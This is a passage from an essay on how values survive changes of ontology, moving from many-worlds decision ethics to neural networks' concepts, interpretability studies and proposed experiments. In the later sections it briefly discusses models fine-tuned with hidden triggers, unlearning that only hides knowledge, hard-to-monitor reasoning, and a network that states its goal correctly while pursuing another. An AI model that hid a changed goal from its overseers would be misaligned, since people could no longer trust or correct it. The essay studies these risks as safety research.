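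The mathematics of expected utility stays the same, but Greaves thinks one of Deutsch's assumptions becomes harder to justify. This assumption requires an agent not to mind how a device measures a given quantity, provided the rewards are the same. She therefore recommends accepting as a basic principle that agents should care about each branch in proportion to its weight. David Papineau had defended a similar move by arguing that nobody can explain why people should be guided by ordinary probabilities either, since people want good results, and a result that was probable but didn't happen is no use to them.

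Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, thinks that in the ordinary case people discount an unlikely victim's pain because they are confident that the victim will never exist. An Everettian knows that the victim will exist, so this reason does not apply.

To illustrate the difference, Price imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to attach a copy of his remaining leg, and he is happy to accept the usual surgical risks. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the copy's only leg, and leave the copy to wake up legless in another ward. He is much less happy, even when told that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

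Price also makes a general point about changes of ontology: "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference". In a single world, people could have preferences only about which outcome occurred, but an Everettian can also have preferences about the whole pattern of branches. Maximising a weighted sum is one way to rank these patterns, but Price does not think rationality requires it. He adds that one can reject weights without counting branches, by holding that every outcome that occurs deserves consideration.

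The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately silly alternative, in which an agent multiplies each branch's weight by its body mass in that branch, because there is more of the agent to care about where it is heavier. Wallace replies that this agent would want its successors with good outcomes to gain body mass and those with bad outcomes to lose it, but none of the successors would see any reason to do so. An agent that branches constantly cannot plan if it is always trying to coerce its future selves.

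Wallace replies to Price that an Everettian troubled by suffering in other branches can give bad outcomes a much lower utility and still use the branch weights. Only someone who refuses to accept any suffering, however small its weight, breaks the axioms, because that refusal violates continuity.

This accommodates people who care a great deal about the worst-off branches, but not those who care about equality itself. Price describes a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. Many people would choose the equal division, although the other leaves no child worse off. Someone might feel the same about seven equally weighted branches, and no utility function that increases with money can represent that preference. Each of their successors would take an extra $100, so the preference violates diachronic consistency. Wallace would call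 it irrational, while Price thinks the axioms beg the question against people who value fairness between branches. The conflict with one's successors makes the preference awkward, but a parent can reasonably prefer an equal division even if no child would have chosen it.

### Preferences with more than one translation

Preferences about ordinary bets carry over easily to a branching universe. Someone who turns down a gamble because a second thousand dollars would be less useful than the first can still turn it down for that reason, since the second thousand is less useful in every branch.

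Other people avoid gambles because they dislike not knowing what will happen. On Greaves's view they have nothing to be ignorant of beforehand, so the dislike might disappear, or become a dislike of inequality between branches, or even a taste for lotteries. Price suggests that an Everettian might accept a trivial loss for most successors to guarantee that one of them wins the jackpot.

The physicist Sean Carroll, a proponent of many worlds, had always held that ethics is the same in many worlds as in a single world governed by chance. In a conversation quoted in *Inequality Penalty*, he had second thoughts, saying that the discussion "might be a life changing moment for me". *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) considers a patient offered a treatment that involves quantum processes with several outcomes, and expresses doubt that a view on which people really split avoids moral conundrums.

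Accepting the Everettian view can also change what counts as fair between people. Papineau and Rowe (2023), in *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, agree with Wallace about the weights but think that Everettians should sometimes choose differently from everyone else. In their example, Ann and Bill will both be in pain for a week, and the only dose of a drug would relieve six units of Ann's pain or four of Bill's. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance of getting the drug, and Bill a 40% chance, relieves 5.2 units on average, compared with 6 if Ann is given it outright.

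Papineau and Rowe see little point in holding the lottery in a single world, because a chance of relief doesn't help Bill if he loses. In a branching universe, a quantum lottery relieves Bill's pain in branches with 40% of the weight. They argue that this can be fair enough to justify the lower average, though they accept that it depends on the details.

Their doctor faces a problem that Wallace raises about a student who prefers physics to history but wants one successor to study each subject. The successor assigned to history could switch to physics without harming the other successor. Similarly, in the branch where Bill wins, the doctor could relieve more pain by giving the drug to Ann instead. To be consistent, the doctor has to value treating Bill after a fair lottery more than overriding the result. Wallace's theory allows this, but the value of what happens in one branch then depends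 on what happens in the others.

The goal of surviving also becomes ambiguous in a branching universe. In each round of quantum Russian roulette, a measurement kills the player in half the remaining weight and makes them rich in the other half. After ten rounds, the survivors have a total weight of 1/1,024, but all of them are rich. Someone who wants to survive could want to survive in as much of the weight as possible or in at least one branch, a distinction they didn't need in a single world. Wallace's axioms support the first reading, because they imply that anyone who prefers living in every branch to dying in every branch must also prefer a greater weight of survival to a smaller one.

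*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that anyone who denies that people always live on in some branch must accept either an essence that makes someone the same person or facts about value that go beyond physics. Everettians such as Carroll and Wallace explicitly reject both.

The largest disagreement concerns people who want to increase total happiness. *Ethics in Many Worlds*, a post on an online forum, imagines that every branch splits into ten each day. Someone can book a five-hour spa visit today or a two-hour visit in ten days. By then there will be 10¹⁰ copies of the visitor, who will enjoy 20 billion hours in total, so waiting produces more hours of enjoyment. By the same reasoning, someone could do enormous good by measuring electrons all day to create more happy people.

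Weighting the branches removes this result. Each later branch has a weight of only 10⁻¹⁰, so the later visit is worth two hours and the earlier one is worth five. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, likewise doubts that value grows exponentially as the world branches, or that the many-worlds interpretation calls for extreme caution.

Another way to avoid the explosion is to argue that copies of an experience add no value because the number of copies isn't well defined. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a tension between this view and the many-worlds interpretation. If every physically possible experience occurs in some branch anyway, a person who cares only about which experiences exist may find that nothing they do makes a difference.

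In the discussion of the spa example, one reader leaned towards the view that branches of lower weight, or "measure", are less real, and pointed out that physicists need the weights to make correct predictions. The post's author replied with a quotation from the physicist Lev Vaidman, "I do not directly experience the measure of my existence", and could not see why an hour of pain should matter less in a lighter branch if it feels the same. The reader answered that people should use the same or related weights for ethics and prediction, since it would be strange to plan for one's own future by weight and value other people's experiences in some other way. On this view, the measure is a generalised way of counting experiences, and doesn't describe how any of them feels. Both accepted that the weights predict what experimenters will see, so no experiment could settle whether the weights should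 also determine how much each person's pain counts.

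## Does the problem arise for trained neural networks?

Someone who comes to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics can notice that an old preference has become ambiguous and stop to think about it. A trained neural network might not, because nobody wrote its goal down in a form it could compare with its new beliefs.

De Blanc's agents have a world model and a separate utility function. In a language model, the same billions of trained numbers determine both what the model predicts and what it tends to do. It produces some output for any input, so nothing in it becomes undefined in the way the heating controller's utility did. The closest equivalent of an ontological crisis would be a change of behaviour caused by a change in an internal representation that the behaviour depends on, such as one for diamonds. That representation would split, merge with another or disappear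 as the network got better at modelling the world, and the network would then pursue something else, although nobody had trained it to.

An ontological crisis could happen during further training or in the middle of a task. During a task the network's weights usually stay fixed, but it may reach a conclusion that changes how it applies a word in its instructions. A larger successor trained from scratch inherits no goal from the smaller model, so the two will share a goal only if the same training attaches the successor's behaviour to the same concept.

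### Goals stated in words

One reader doubted that Wentworth's pointers problem was hard, because an advanced AI would understand English. The reader also expected such an AI to know what people would want their words to refer to if their concepts were more coherent. The user of a language model can type "diamond", whereas the programmers of a diamond maximizer had to find carbon in a model they couldn't read. People can also keep using a word after the theory behind it changes. A model that learns the new physics from human writing will usually learn how people now use the old words, much as it can learn that physicists now use "mass" to mean rest mass.

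Developers already rely on this kind of understanding. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges possible answers against principles written in ordinary sentences, and its judgements guide further training.

Wentworth replied that knowing what people mean doesn't make an AI do it. Another participant questioned whether the AI would know what they mean. Its concept of a fusion generator might include only what matters for efficient fusion, while a person's concept also includes safety rules. Both would use the same words, just as successive theories in physics have used "gravity" for different concepts. This second objection seems weak for fusion generators, because human writing about reactors is full of safety rules. It is stronger for things few people have written about.

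The two objections can also combine. A network might use one representation of diamonds to answer questions and another to choose actions. New text about physics could update the first without changing the second. The network would then give correct answers about what its goal ought to mean while acting to achieve something else.

### Whether networks form the same concepts

Shared words are more reassuring if the concepts behind them also match. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could mean. Researchers can also graft part of one neural network onto another or merge two networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

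In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations converge on a common model of reality as the networks grow and learn from more data. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis* and tested it on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. More capable language models matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of this agreement came from how researchers measured it. Standard measures give two networks a higher similarity score when they describe each item with more numbers, even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the data so that captions no longer matched pictures,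 then counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. A common measure of how networks arrange all the items had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two networks give an item the same nearest neighbours. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change both the scale and the kind of property being measured. The local measures compare relationships and the global ones depend on geometry, so the difference in results may not be due only to scale.

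Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how detailed the remaining agreement between vision and language networks is. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may be barely related to it, because nothing closer is available. In a much larger collection, a vision network can find another car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the share of the ten nearest neighbours on which the two networks agreed fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per item to about one for every twelve items. The lower figure was still far above chance. But pairs of networks that both used images, or both used text, kept agreeing as the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain the drop.

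Image and text models therefore seem to share broad categories but to arrange the contents of each category differently. The shared categories are encouraging for a goal such as protecting dogs, but they help less with questions like whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, which depend on distinctions inside a category. A language model may share finer concepts with people than with a vision model, because it learns from human writing, but neither study tested that. Agreement is least certain where an AI knows more than people do, as AlphaZero did about chess, because there may be no human concept to match.

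### Values with many supports

Shard theory, the basis of Turner's diamond proposal, suggests another reason for optimism. It treats a value as many separate influences on behaviour, so a change in one concept need not disable them all. Human appetite works somewhat like this. People recognise food by its look, smell and taste, and by how they feel after eating it. They still wanted it after chemists redescribed it as protein, fat and carbohydrate, because the new description did not change those cues.

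A network with many cues for diamond might keep pursuing something through a change of ontology, but different cues could lead it towards different things. Similarly, an artificial sweetener tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy, so whether it is a good substitute depends on why someone wanted the sugar.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities will probably generalise further than its alignment. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. Human intelligence now works in settings our ancestors never encountered, and people use it to invent contraception. For ontology, the worry is that training may tie a value to a crude feature that the network discards when it reasons better. Evidence corrects a network's false predictions, but it doesn't determine what a value should refer to once its original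 object is no longer in the network's model of the world.

The comparison with evolution supports only part of this worry. People's values do not match what evolution selected for, but they have survived changes of ontology fairly well. Evolution mostly rewarded things that people encountered often, such as sugar, fat and sex, and people still want them whatever science discovers about them. If AI training works similarly, the greater danger may be that a network learns the wrong value at the start, as the CoinRun agents did.

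### Features before and after training

Researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for changes in a network's concepts. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. They call the items *features*, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most features in place. *SAEPO* (2026) tracked a small language model while it learned to solve maths and coding problems. Of the 1,000 features active most often at the start, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 at the end. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained one autoencoder per layer on activations from every stage of training, so the list of features stayed the same throughout. The changes were small and gradual, and mostly affected a few features for the format of an answer. Adding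 those features to the original model recovered most of the gain in accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, appears to change a model's features more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning created many features that were almost unique to the new model and removed a considerable part of the old ones, while reinforcement learning did little of either.

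It is unclear how much of this turnover is real. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the raw activations barely changed during fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed above 0.96. But in one layer of a model learning maths problems, the cosine similarity for features fell from 0.793 to 0.708. Either small changes in the activations matter a great deal or the autoencoder exaggerates them.

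Autoencoders are also unreliable because their features can vary between training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that large autoencoders share only about 30% of their features when trained on the same data from different random starting points. The match was 93.3% for an autoencoder with just 15 features. A long list of features is therefore only one of many possible descriptions of a network, and a change in the list doesn't prove that the network has new concepts.

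Some of the changes matter. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a model on maths and found that the changes were concentrated in a small group of features. The model's maths performance dropped rapidly when the researchers set those features to zero, while zeroing random features had little effect.

These studies don't show what happens to a goal when the concept that defines it changes, because they measured skills and features rather than goals. The training tasks, such as maths, coding and refusing harmful requests, also create little need for a model to change how it represents what the world contains.

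A model's behaviour can also get worse while its concepts stay much the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, for example by giving them hidden triggers. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. Such a model hasn't had an ontological crisis, because it uses its existing concepts in a new way.

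Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A concept can therefore remain in a network after it has stopped affecting behaviour. If the same is true of concepts that a network has replaced, developers might be able to find an old one and reconnect a goal to it.

### What individual neurons represent

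Checking whether a concept has survived would be easier if single neurons had readable meanings. For years most researchers thought neurons lacked them, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that those researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of one language model, about 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

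The essay's most relevant result for ontology comes from image models. Cammarata trained versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific cars. This resembles a mild model refinement in Armstrong's sense, since a goal about cars could attach to all the finer neurons together. But if a trainer used only pictures of taxis when rewarding the larger network, it might learn a goal about taxis, while the smaller network would have learned a goal about cars from the same pictures.

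Cammarata also describes neurons whose meaning grows during training. One detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Although each step is easy to follow, an agent that valued whatever activated this neuron would end up with a different goal, as Armstrong's agent did by making one natural extension after another.

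Other studies also found that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron adds the name "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and a Gospel, which seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and their outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

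A network can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in one model, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons they needed for each token (a word or part of a word). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so anyone checking a larger model would have far more to read.

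Written reasoning may not be a reliable substitute, either for Claude models or for others. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model could come to interpret its goal differently without writing anything that reveals the change.

### Relying on judgement

Some developers now expect a model to use judgement where its instructions run out. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI wants models to understand human intentions and values well enough to do this. In the Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should consider how a user might respond to new information and help them reflect,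 without treating its prediction of their answer as a decision they have already made. The same approach applies to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Spec.

This is close to Armstrong's advice for a splintered concept. If a user asked such a model to lower a patient's total cholesterol, it would point out the ambiguity and find out what the user wanted. This approach works when the model notices the ambiguity and the user can understand it, but it helps less with a distinction that means nothing to the user, or one that the model draws internally and never mentions.

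Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several reasons all point to the same answer, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The training examples in Armstrong's factory had the same weakness.

### Separating a change of ontology from ordinary generalisation

Holtman's distinction applies here too, since a network can fail because it meets unfamiliar inputs or because its own concepts have changed. Most of the evidence concerns only one part of the problem:

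| Evidence | Inputs | Internal concepts | Bearing on ontological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agents that go right | New | Change not tested | Ordinary generalisation |
| HappyFaces classifiers | New combinations | Same kind of input features | Mostly ordinary generalisation |
| Features in reinforcement learning (*SAEPO*) | Familiar tasks | Mostly unchanged | Concepts are stable, but goals untested |
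| Features in supervised fine-tuning | Familiar tasks | Possibly many changes | Concepts may change, but goals untested |
| Image models of different sizes (Cammarata) | Same training data | Finer in larger models | Concepts differ, but the models have no goals |

An experiment could separate the two causes by keeping the inputs the same and changing the concepts. Researchers could train a network to collect fuel in a simulated world where all fuel looks and burns alike. They would then train it to predict recordings from a wider world, where two kinds of fuel behave differently. During this stage, they would give no rewards and would not change the part of the network that chooses actions. A control copy would get the same amount of training on recordings of new places that contain only the original fuel.

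The researchers would then return both copies to the original world. If only the first had become worse at collecting fuel, unfamiliar scenes could not be the reason, and extra training in general would be an unlikely one. The researchers would still need to confirm that the first copy now represented two kinds of fuel, for example by swapping activations between runs and checking its predictions. Finally, they could give both copies a choice between the two fuels, to compare how the network with the new concepts and the network with the old concepts extended their goal.

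In a version for language models, researchers could train a model to conserve an invented substance, then train it further on documents that replace the theory of that substance with a new one. They would train a control model on documents that apply the old theory to unfamiliar cases. They would then compare the models' choices, first in situations where both theories favored the same action and then where they did not. The invented theory would have to differ from phlogiston, caloric and other well-known cases, because a model trained on accounts of those might copy what people did when the theories were abandoned.
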